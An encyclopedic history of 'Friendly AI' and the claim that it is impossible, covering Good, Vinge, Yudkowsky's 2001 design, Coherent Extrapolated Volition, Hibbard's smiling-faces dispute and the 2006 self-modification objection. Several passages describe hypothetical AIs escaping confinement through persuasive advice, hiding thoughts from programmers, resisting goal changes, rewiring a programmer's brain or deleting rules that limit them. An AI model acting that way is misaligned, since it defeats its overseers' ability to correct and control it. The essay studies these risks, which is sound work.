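# Friendly AI and the claim that it is theoretically impossible

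## Before 2001: superintelligence, goals and what a guarantee could mean

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, usually imagined as smarter than any human, that reliably acts for the good of humanity. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who published his first design for one in 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had helped found in 2000, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics soon objected that a Friendly AI was impossible in theory. In 2006 Yudkowsky replied that this objection applies to every possible mind, including human minds. The argument has continued since, and people on both sides have often meant different things by "impossible". The argument also rests on older ideas about machines that design better machines.

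### The intelligence explosion

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried about speed, writing that people can in theory criticise what a machine does but may understand its conduct only long after the criticism could have made a difference, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

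In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first step follows from his definition, but the rest assumes that each gain in intelligence is large enough to yield another, which Good asserted without argument. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000, but none was.

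Good welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vinge (1993) quoted in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

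Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave his paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued mainly by analogy. Natural selection tests designs in the world, at the pace of births and deaths, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge allowed that superhuman intelligence might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

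Vinge doubted both of the obvious safeguards. The first was to lock the machine up and use only its answers. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. Neither argument proves that a benevolent superhuman machine cannot exist, since the first concerns a machine that is already trying to escape and the second concerns which machines people will choose to build. Vinge also held that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions,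 and Friendly AI is a proposal about how to set them.

By September 1998, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating the subject on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. One thread in a published selection from that exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) is about whether humans could understand posthuman minds at all.

### Whether goals survive rewriting

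A machine's goal system determines which outcomes it ranks above others, and so which actions it selects. It need not involve feelings or awareness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite chess programs, which rank positions and pick moves that lead to better ones, to show that a machine can pursue preferences without being conscious. A goal can also be dangerous without being hostile. The Singularity Institute saw the danger as indifference, because humans need scarce resources to live and a machine with other goals may use those resources for something else.

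The goal system of a machine like Good's is part of its design, so a machine that can rewrite its design can rewrite its goals. In recursive self-improvement, each version builds a better successor, and the goals could change at every step. A designer who got the first version right would still have to ask whether later versions would be right too.

A machine that judges each proposed redesign by its present goals will usually reject one that replaces those goals, because its successor would stop serving them. This is a reason to expect goals to last. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied the same reasoning to old magazine covers on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. He argued that even advanced aliens would not re-engineer themselves to find soft skin attractive, because an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has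 no wish to become one that likes soft skin.

This gives the machine a motive to keep its goals, but it may not be able to. It may make a mistake in the new code or, like Good, be unable to foresee what a more intelligent machine will do. Some methods of improvement don't even provide the motive. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of directed evolution, in which programs vary at random and the experimenter keeps the best performers. Nothing in that procedure keeps the goal the same from one generation to the next. A machine could also preserve its original goal perfectly and still do harm, if that goal was bad.

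### Optimisation processes and the space of minds

Yudkowsky preferred to avoid arguments about whether a machine is "really" intelligent. He used the broader term *optimisation process* for anything that steers outcomes towards a target. A human engineer does this by planning, and a chess AI does it by searching for winning moves. Natural selection does it without a plan, by retaining the chance mutations that help organisms reproduce.

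Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure the strength of such a process. Count all the states that could have come about and call the number N. Then count the states that rank at least as high as the actual result in the process's order of preference, and call that number n. A random pick would do as well with probability n/N, and the power of the process in bits is

log₂(N / n).

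A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and only one opens it, so reliably opening the lock takes about 13 bits. Twenty bits are enough to hit a target of one in a million. The measure ignores the resources used, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every option, would therefore score highest. Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources used and treating intelligence as *efficient* optimisation. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer has done, but by this standard it is far less intelligent than a human engineer.

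Another commenter objected that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of *some* preference. Yudkowsky answered that the description is worth making only when it lets people make predictions in advance. Someone who plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Friendly AI reflects a similar hope that people might know what outcome a machine is moving towards without being able to follow each step.

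*Mind design space* is the set of all possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky pictures the space as a map in which a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest is every other possible mind. Minds are in turn a subset of optimisation processes, which also include natural selection, since it builds complex machinery without being a mind. Humans resemble one another because they share a brain design, and a complex adaptation with many interdependent parts can evolve only if nearly every member of the species carries those parts. AI designs don't have to resemble one another for this reason. Yudkowsky concluded that two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, and that imagining oneself in a machine's place is a poor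 way to predict its behaviour.

### "Every" and "at least one"

"Every door in this building is locked" is a universal statement, so one unlocked door refutes it, however many locked doors the caretaker has tried. The same unlocked door proves the existential statement "at least one door is unlocked." To refute that, the caretaker must try every door or find a reason that covers them all, such as a central switch that locks them together.

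Denying that something exists is also a universal statement, although it may not look like one. "There is no unlocked door" and "every door is locked" make the same claim. Logicians write ∃x for "there is at least one x", ∀x for "for every x" and ¬ for "not". If U(x) stands for "x is unlocked", then

¬∃x U(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬U(x).

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, supposes that a mind involves at least a billion two-way design choices. That gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 different minds, so a statement about all of them is much harder to believe than a statement about at least one. But a statement can be true of every member of even an infinite set. No whole number is both odd and even, for example, because the definitions rule it out. A statement about all minds could likewise be true if it rested on something common to all of them,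 such as a law of physics or a theorem about computation. A statement about at least one mind has a different weakness, because a suitable mind may exist without anyone having a way to find it.

### Proof, probability and safety margin

People who ask for a guarantee may be asking for different things. A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order, including lists nobody has tried. The proof covers only the routine as written, so a list may still come out scrambled if a memory chip fails.

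A high probability of success allows for a stated chance of failure. That figure needs a basis, usually a record of past cases or a well-tested model. Yudkowsky observed that researchers can use statistics to estimate the annual probability of an asteroid strike, and precise models to bound the risk of a disaster in a physics experiment. He wrote that neither was available for catastrophes caused by AI.

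Engineers often rely on a safety margin instead. In Yudkowsky's example, a bridge must carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. The engineers can choose a design they are able to analyse, so they need not predict whether an arbitrary structure would hold. They need good grounds for saying that the bridge's breaking point exceeds 30 tons, but not the exact figure. If they calculate 90 tons and the true figure is 45, the bridge still stands. The method works partly because lorries do not search for weaknesses in the bridge, as Vinge's imprisoned machine would in its confinement.

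Showing that a proof is unattainable therefore does not rule out having good grounds for trusting a machine.

### Four claims of impossibility

Four different claims appear in the dispute over Friendly AI:

- The existence claim: no friendly AI can exist at all.
- The general-test claim: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is friendly.
- The prior-knowledge claim: nobody can show that a powerful AI is friendly before running it.
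- The outcome claim: no proof about an AI can guarantee how its actions turn out in the real world.

The example of a household robot shows how one of these claims can be false while another is true, but not which of them hold for a machine smarter than people. In this example, a robot is friendly if it never chooses an action that is likely, given what its sensors report, to hurt anyone. If a manufacturer builds a friendly robot that only folds laundry, the existence claim is false for household robots. The general-test claim may still be true, because building one harmless robot doesn't give an inspector a way to sort every possible robot program. (Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns tests of this kind.) The two claims cannot both be true, because if no friendly robot were possible, an inspector could test every design perfectly by labelling them all "unfriendly".

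The lack of a general test does not settle the prior-knowledge claim either. The laundry robot's program may be short enough for an engineer to check line by line before switching it on, even though no method works for all programs. Suppose instead that every powerful robot had to learn its work through years of trial and error, and that no engineer could understand the resulting program. Some of these robots might still be friendly. The prior-knowledge claim would then be true of them, and the existence claim would be false.

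The outcome claim can be false even if the engineer proves that the laundry robot will never choose an action its sensors show to be dangerous. Suppose the robot folds a sheet and leaves it on a chair. The dog then drags the sheet onto the stairs, and somebody slips on it.

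## 2001 to 2005: the first Friendly AI design, its critics and the question of what to guarantee

In September 2000 Yudkowsky put aside *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long paper on how to build an AI, to write a small companion piece called "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft on a mailing list on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. By then the companion was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He separated the two in May and released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then chief technology officer of the company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

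Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any system advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and by whatever that system later became. He therefore ruled out methods that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false. He proposed a working model rather than a list of beneficial actions. Under this model, the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should address any it found, and should try to fulfil people's requests.

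He thought it nearly certain that programmers would get some of this wrong. A theoretical case for Friendly AI therefore had to show that a design could recover from its makers' mistakes, and much of the book is about how it might recover. He wrote that learning what is friendly might be harder in absolute terms than giving a machine the goal of learning it, but that anyone able to build a dangerously capable AI would already have solved the general problem of learning. The problem specific to Friendly AI was therefore how to give the machine that goal.

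### Goals and the means to them

The design starts from a distinction between ends and means. A supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it values only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. For example, two people might both want a wet sponge, but one puts the sponge in water while the other sets it on fire, believing that fire makes sponges wet. They have the same supergoal, so better information is enough to correct the second person's mistake.

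Yudkowsky gave an example with numbers. An AI assigns a value of 23.75 to doing A and 8.94 to not doing it, so A is worth 14.81 more than its alternative. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E inherits a value of

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

Suppose the AI then learns something that lowers the value of doing A to 19. The advantage of A falls to 10.06, and the value of E falls to 8.35, because E is valuable only as a means to A. If the AI found that E did not lead to A at all, it would have no reason to pursue E.

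In what Yudkowsky called a "cleanly Friendly" system, Friendliness is the only supergoal and everything else gets its value in this way. For example, programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself. Yudkowsky told them to ask why they wanted this, rather than make self-improvement a second supergoal with a high value. Their reason was that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. If the AI has that reason too, it will value self-improvement only as far as the reason holds.

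People most often asked him whether a subgoal might override the supergoal. In his example, a user asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. In a clean system, the AI values the proof only because the user asked for it and fulfilling requests is friendly, so killing the user would defeat the plan's purpose. The disaster could still happen if a programmer made the proof itself a supergoal, or if the AI failed to look far enough ahead. To guard against short-sightedness, he suggested crude alarms, such as having the AI count the grams of matter an action would affect and think for longer when the number is large.

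He also expected small mistakes of this sort to show up in the laboratory first. This is less reassuring, because it assumes the AI will spend some time at a stage where it makes such mistakes but can't do much damage. But elsewhere in the book he advised designers to plan for an AI that goes from its starting point to superintelligence in weeks or hours.

### Why the supergoal had to be uncertain

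Better information corrects a mistaken subgoal but not a mistaken supergoal. A machine that judges every change by its present goals will resist changes to a mistaken goal as firmly as changes to a good one.

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the Singularity Institute, describes a factory AI whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. If the managers decided they wanted red cars, an AI able to understand the change would resist it, because a future self that painted cars red would fail at its current goal. It would also resist any attempt to make its goals more flexible.

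Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its supergoal as a hypothesis. The AI would regard its current description of Friendliness as its best estimate of what Friendliness is, not as the definition, and would accept that the estimate might be wrong. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI's description, much as the word "sky" refers to the sky and not to anyone's beliefs about it. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, there is an 81% chance that both hold and the plan is friendly.

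This gives the AI a reason to accept correction. It may not know whether Friendliness requires X or Y, but it can predict that it will choose correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Whichever answer is right, the AI therefore has a reason to ask the programmers and to keep them able to answer.

But Yudkowsky recognised that attaching a number to each goal and letting programmers adjust it does not produce this behaviour. The AI might come to value whatever raises the number, such as a particular sequence of keystrokes, and then try to produce the keystrokes itself. In his words, calling the number a "probability" "doesn't make it one." The AI has to treat the keystrokes as evidence about something else.

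### A mistaken instruction

In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. Yudkowsky wrote four versions of the scene, each with a different AI design. The first AI is certain of its goal and ignores the programmer's protests, because changing the goal would mean fewer copies. The second AI's deeper goal is to keep the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain to be satisfied with anything. The third AI understands that the instruction mattered only as a sign of what a sane programmer wanted. It accepts the correction at once, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. The fourth AI has the same understanding and has also practiced noticing when it might be wrong. It decides that a ten-second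 delay would do little harm, so it asks the programmer before acting.

The book also contains figures that show how a correction could work as evidence. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that the copying plan is friendly. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them according to whether such a plan is friendly and what the programmer then says about it:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
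|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan is friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Plan is unfriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

When the programmer objects, the AI knows that it must be in one of the 9,009 worlds in the middle column. The plan is unfriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that it is unfriendly rises from 10% to

9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9%.

A single sentence has overturned a confident belief. The calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and the AI needs no separate command to obey.

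If no one objects, the AI becomes more confident in its plan. In the right-hand column, the plan is friendly in 17,991 of 18,891 worlds, which makes the AI about 95% sure that the plan is friendly, even though it would kill everyone. The arithmetic makes the AI respond to objections but not wait for them, so the AI needs the habit of asking first in the last version of the scene.

The result depends heavily on the AI's assumption that a programmer would condemn a friendly plan only 9 times in 90,000. If the AI put that figure at one in ten, the middle column would hold 9,000 friendly worlds and 9,000 unfriendly ones, and the objection would leave it 50% confident that the plan was friendly. The AI gets its high opinion of the programmers from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky called this "an unfortunate circularity" but argued that it was not fatal, since an AI can test whether people's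 statements turn out to be true. He accepted that an AI that already had reason to think their statements worthless might not respond to any amount of reassurance.

His remedy was to teach the AI where the statements come from. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, which shows the AI that keystrokes can differ from intentions. The programmer later admits a factual mistake, which shows that an intention can rest on a false belief. Eventually the AI would learn to examine the reasoning that produces people's moral opinions. It would examine its own code the same way, as something people wrote for reasons, and give the code no more authority than those reasons deserved. If a programmer then said the whole design had been a mistake, the AI would help replace it.

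This questioning has no obvious stopping point, because the AI must use some of its existing standards to judge the others. Yudkowsky answered that people are in the same position, and that an AI could revise its standards from within, as a careful human philosopher revises a set of beliefs. He admitted to being "still slightly shaky" on part of this and described his conclusion, which he had reached only that April, as very tentative.

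### Rules for a young machine

Yudkowsky used the term *injunction* for a rule that an AI would follow even when a calculation about the case at hand seemed to favour breaking it. Always leaving for the airport half an hour early is a rule of this kind. It wastes time on most trips, but it is worthwhile over the years because being half an hour late can mean losing the ticket and perhaps a whole day, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong on the way. Programmers could also supply injunctions against harms that a young AI could not yet foresee.

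An *ethical injunction* allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break the rule by mistake than to break it correctly. His main example was that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI concludes that it ought to hide something because the programmers would panic and rewrite it, they would probably be right to panic. The AI can see in advance that if it later becomes convinced that "this case is different", its conviction will be poor evidence that it is right.

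These injunctions are information for an AI that already wants to be friendly, whereas Asimov's laws hold back a robot that might otherwise do harm. Yudkowsky thought that forbidding exceptions could strengthen a person's resolve, because people feel differently about an absolute promise, but that doing so in an AI would make the rule less sensitive to circumstances and "not one bit stronger".

He saw a difficulty with the rule against concealment. He could easily imagine wanting a far more intelligent AI to conceal its actions from him, so a mature AI would need some way to set the rule aside. But a young AI that decided it was mature enough would probably be malfunctioning. He suggested an exception for an AI with superhuman intelligence and a healthy margin of error. He argued that an AI would not be tempted to flatter itself as people do, since human overconfidence is a product of evolution.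 This argument addresses vanity but not ordinary miscalculation, which he left to the margin of error. The rule also would not restrain an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, since, as he noted, such an AI might not care about injunctions at all.

### What the book promised

Yudkowsky set three requirements for an acceptable design, none of which was a proof of safety. The first was that "Friendly" should have a clear enough meaning. He thought at least 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unfriendly, and the AI's idea of Friendliness had to match human judgement at least that well. Another requirement, a political one, was that whatever any individual might gain or lose from the choices still left open had to be tiny compared with what everyone would gain.

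The assurance was called "navigational feasibility", and it compared risks. The AI should be less likely to go wrong than a human mind copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence, and ideally it would be obviously better. If it wasn't, the difference in risk between the AI and the copied human, or between launching the AI today and launching it tomorrow, should be small compared with the risk of a planetary catastrophe from nanotechnological weapons, biological warfare or an unfriendly AI. By this standard, a project could be justified in launching an AI with a considerable chance of failure if waiting were even more dangerous.

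Yudkowsky wrote that "the risk cannot be eliminated", and when an imaginary questioner asks what happens if something goes wrong despite every precaution, his answer begins "Nothing in this world is perfectly safe." For a primitive system without general intelligence, he thought nothing could be guaranteed even in the comparative sense. *What is Friendly AI?* says that creating a Friendly AI looked possible, but that the field could not yet be certain anyone could do it.

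He nevertheless wanted a wide margin of safety, and hoped to look back afterwards and see that the project had never come close to failing. He suggested two ways to gain confidence before the AI became powerful:

- In a *wisdom tournament*, the AI simulates what it would do with half its mind shut down, false information, bugs in its code or a built-in wish to destroy. If it still behaves well, it probably has moral strength to spare.
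- A *flight recorder* stores everything that goes into the AI, so that engineers can reconstruct any moment of its history and look for hidden thoughts. A complete check would take as much computing power as the AI had used since the day it was switched on, so only very rich projects could afford one.

The wisdom tournament and the recorder both have limits that follow from the book's own assumptions. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that the AI's thinking is opaque and that it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. The AI runs the wisdom tournament itself, so the result is most informative when the AI is already honest. The recorder does not depend on the AI's honesty, but people would have to build the tools for reading it without the AI's help, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to find that extremely burdensome.

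Creating Friendly AI therefore conceded from the start that no one can guarantee what a machine will bring about in the world (the outcome claim). The book offered only a comparison of risks, which that claim does not contradict. The prior-knowledge claim is a more serious problem for the book, because even a comparison needs some estimate of how likely the AI is to fail, and Yudkowsky gave no method for calculating one.

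### Goertzel's doubts

Goertzel admired the book but did not adopt its design. In his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), he considered how to give good values to Novamente, the AI system he was developing. He put more weight than Yudkowsky on what a young AI would learn from living and working with its teachers, and less on the structure of its goals.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel asked which values were likely to last through repeated self-modification. He doubted that something as specific as benevolence towards human beings would last, and thought broader principles had a better chance. He favoured joy, growth and choice, which he combined under the name "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

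Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a Friendly AI would not choose to drop its goals, just as Gandhi would not have chosen to become evil. But this argument covers only changes that the AI understands and chooses. Goertzel's doubt also applies to a value whose meaning slowly shifts as the AI's picture of the world changes. For example, a vastly more intelligent mind might no longer see "human" as an important category.

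Broader values carry their own risk. A machine that cared only about joy and growth might replace people with something happier that grew faster, which would serve its goal perfectly. Including choice reduces this danger, but only if the machine continues to count human choices among those that matter. That requires the specific concern for humans that Goertzel thought fragile. He doubted only that this kind of goal would last, and still hoped that people could influence the outcome. In 2006 he developed this idea into an argument based on the complexity of the world.

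### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about what the goal should be, a question *Creating Friendly AI* had already partly answered. He did not want the AI to inherit its programmers' personal opinions, so he proposed to base its values on what nearly all humans have in common. Selfish wishes would tend to cancel out, since each person favours someone different, while shared altruistic ones would add up. The AI would not settle every disagreement by choosing the midpoint. If one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes to share it equally, giving the first child three-quarters is not a fair compromise.

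*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from May 2004, is a fuller attempt. Yudkowsky joked at the start that it would stay up to date until late June. He began with the example of a person who wants a diamond that is in box B, but wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for A. The person decides to take A, but in a clear sense wants B. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting *volition*.

In the box example, a person's request differs from what the person wants because of one missing fact. *Extrapolated* volition goes much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would estimate this for everyone and act only where the results were *coherent*, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and few strongly conflicted. A person's wishes would count for less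 where they contradicted one another or where the AI's estimate of them was too uncertain. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act.

He meant this as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for starting the process, rather than a permanent government, and people's extrapolated wishes might replace it with something else. This avoids fixing the moral opinions of 2004 for ever, which was also the purpose of the uncertain supergoal in the earlier book. But the 2001 AI learned mainly from its programmers and worked back to the human nature behind their opinions, while the 2004 design drew explicitly on humanity as a whole.

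The proposal raises problems that better engineering would not remove. A person might reach different conclusions depending on which facts they learned first, in which case there is no single answer to what that person "would" want. Different people's wishes might also diverge as they learned more, leaving the AI little to act on. The result is also hard to check. If the AI reports that wiser versions of humanity would want something nearly everyone now finds repellent, people have no obvious way to tell a moral discovery from a programming error. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" review the predicted result and veto it, but not alter it. The judge could block an obviously horrific outcome, but would be one of the less informed people the procedure was meant to improve upon.

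The essay also changed what a designer ought to guarantee. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed while a machine rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. He saw the hard part as finding a framework for the goal that would not lead to human extinction.

### Hibbard and the tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had published a simpler proposal in February 2001, two months before Yudkowsky's announcement. He wanted to give machines emotions in place of laws. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when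 they were unhappy, and would learn to predict which actions would make people happy. Hibbard described the emotion he wanted as unconditional love for all humans.

Hibbard also became a regular critic of the Singularity Institute. He criticised its guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003 and its theory of collective volition, an earlier name for the 2004 proposal, in December 2005, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page that lists his writings. Part of the disagreement was political. Hibbard favoured regulating AI, while Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that regulators would probably adopt unworkable theories of Friendliness and get in the way of better ones.

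Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard's proposal in his 2006 draft chapter, asking whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. A machine that learns from examples of happy people may learn a rule about happiness or a rule about the shape of a mouth, since both fit the examples. While the machine can do little more than tell jokes and run errands, both rules lead to much the same behaviour. Once it can rearrange matter at will, the rule about mouths leads it to make as many smiling mouths as possible, and molecular pictures take fewer resources to make than people. Yudkowsky compared this with a much-repeated story, perhaps only a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to recognise cloudy weather instead, because the tanks in its photographs had appeared on cloudy days.

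On 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) quoted and answered three objections from Hibbard in *Re: Two draft papers*. First, Hibbard said he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. Second, he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would certainly not mistake a molecule for a happy person. Third, he said that in a 2004 paper he had replaced the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised, while the other would learn how to make those humans happy.

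Yudkowsky answered that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from examples, and that Hibbard had not shown an algorithm that avoided it. Even a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same wrong rule from the same photographs. The mistake looks stupid only to somebody who already knows what the programmers wanted. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with little faces, so nobody can correct it for doing so by telling it that those don't count. Once it could make them, he wrote, the vast number of smiles would outweigh people's frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the newer version.

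Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell a molecule from a person, but that ability doesn't determine whether its reward depends on the difference. His reply about accuracy misses this. Yudkowsky's argument shows how training on a narrow set of examples can go wrong, but not that every possible training method must. The 2004 version improves somewhat on a fixed recogniser, since people could keep objecting while the machine was still weak. It offers less protection against a machine that can change people. Such a machine could get all the agreement it needed by rewiring everyone's brain for contentment, as the second AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue planned to do to its programmer. In September 2012 Hibbard published a piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", the column in which the proposal had appeared.

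In the same June 2006 message, Yudkowsky complained that people who propose a Friendly AI can escape almost any criticism by promising to use a different algorithm. He made an exception for Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent and is precise enough for a critic to show where it would fail. *Creating Friendly AI* does not meet this standard either, because it contains diagrams and a few sample probabilities but no algorithm that anyone could run or prove anything about.

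Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer espoused the book's ideas and had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". He said he would not enjoy seeing people quote the book as a bad example, but he had published it, and "it is a legitimate example of what not to do." He gave up the design but kept the aim, and the draft chapter that had provoked Hibbard also contained his answer to people who said the aim was impossible.

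## 2006: the claim that Friendly AI is impossible, and the answer that it covers every mind

Yudkowsky (2006) titled his draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* because he thought people underestimated both the good and the harm AI could do. One draft is dated 31 August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2008. In much of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns against false confidence. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, provided people know that they don't know. He was more afraid that researchers would accumulate working algorithms until they had a powerful AI, without understanding how the whole system worked, and still believe it would be friendly. He had also met people who were too sure that nobody could ever build a friendly AI, and he answered them in the same chapter.

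### The self-modification objection

According to Yudkowsky, people commonly reacted to his project by declaring at once that it was impossible, since a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI can change its own code.
2. Whatever keeps the AI friendly is part of that code.
3. The AI can therefore remove whatever keeps it friendly.
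4. The AI will therefore remove it, so no powerful AI stays friendly.

Yudkowsky named nobody who held this view. In his June 2006 message to Hibbard, he explained that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people, but in most cases he couldn't. He had met the arguments in conversation or on email lists, and people don't expect an email written in half an hour to meet the standards of a journal article. Readers of the chapter have only his one-sentence summary of the objection and can't check whether anyone had a better version of it.

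The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar claim under his own name. Yampolskiy (2020) quotes him in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* as saying that no purely technical strategy is workable, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence produced. This version doesn't mention source code, so hiding the code from the machine would not answer it.

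Yudkowsky himself once believed something close to this. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), he recalled that he did not consider Friendly AI at first because deceiving a superintelligence about the right course of action seemed obviously impossible and useless. He was then thinking of friendliness as a trick played on the machine. Kurzweil's "measures" and the objectors' "constraints" suggest much the same picture, in which the machine already wants to do something else and people are trying to stop it.

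### Ability and motive

Yudkowsky first replied that the objectors had confused what an AI could do with what it would do. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake and illustrated it with someone who reasons that bigger cheesecakes take more intelligence to make, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This person has forgotten to ask whether the superintelligence would want to make any.

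He found the same gap in arguments on every side of the debate. Some people said AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Others said it could save millions of lives with new medicines, so somebody should build it. Still others said it could do every job better than people, so people would have nothing left to do. All of them had left out the words "and the AI would decide to do so". Their conclusions might still be true, but the arguments needed a further reason to think the AI would make that decision.

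The self-modification objection has a gap between its third and fourth steps. An AI with free access to its own code could change its goals, but whether it would depends on its current goals. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, "because currently I prefer that my fellow humans not die."

The word "currently" matters, because everything depends on which goals the AI uses to judge the change. Suppose an AI scores possible futures by how well people fare in them. It expects a score of 100 if it keeps this goal. If it adopted the goal of making cheesecake instead, people would fare badly, and the score would be 20. By the standards of the cheesecake goal, however, that same future would score 1,000. With U for the present goal and V for the new one:

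U(keep) = 100, U(switch) = 20, V(switch) = 1,000.

An AI that judges both futures by its present goal compares a score of 100 with a score of 20 and refuses to change the goal. A badly designed AI might compare the 100 it scores now with the 1,000 it would score afterwards under the new goal, and accept the change. The pill example therefore doesn't show that every AI would keep its goals. But the objectors had said that no powerful AI could stay friendly, so Yudkowsky only had to show that an AI able to change its goals won't necessarily do so.

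The objection is much stronger against a machine whose rules conflict with its goal. If engineers build an AI to make as much cheesecake as possible, and then add a rule against taking sugar from people's kitchens, the rule limits how much cheesecake it can make, so the AI has a motive to delete the rule as well as the ability. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, since he had contrasted his own design with Asimov's laws on the same grounds in 2001. He denied only that every possible AI must be built this way.

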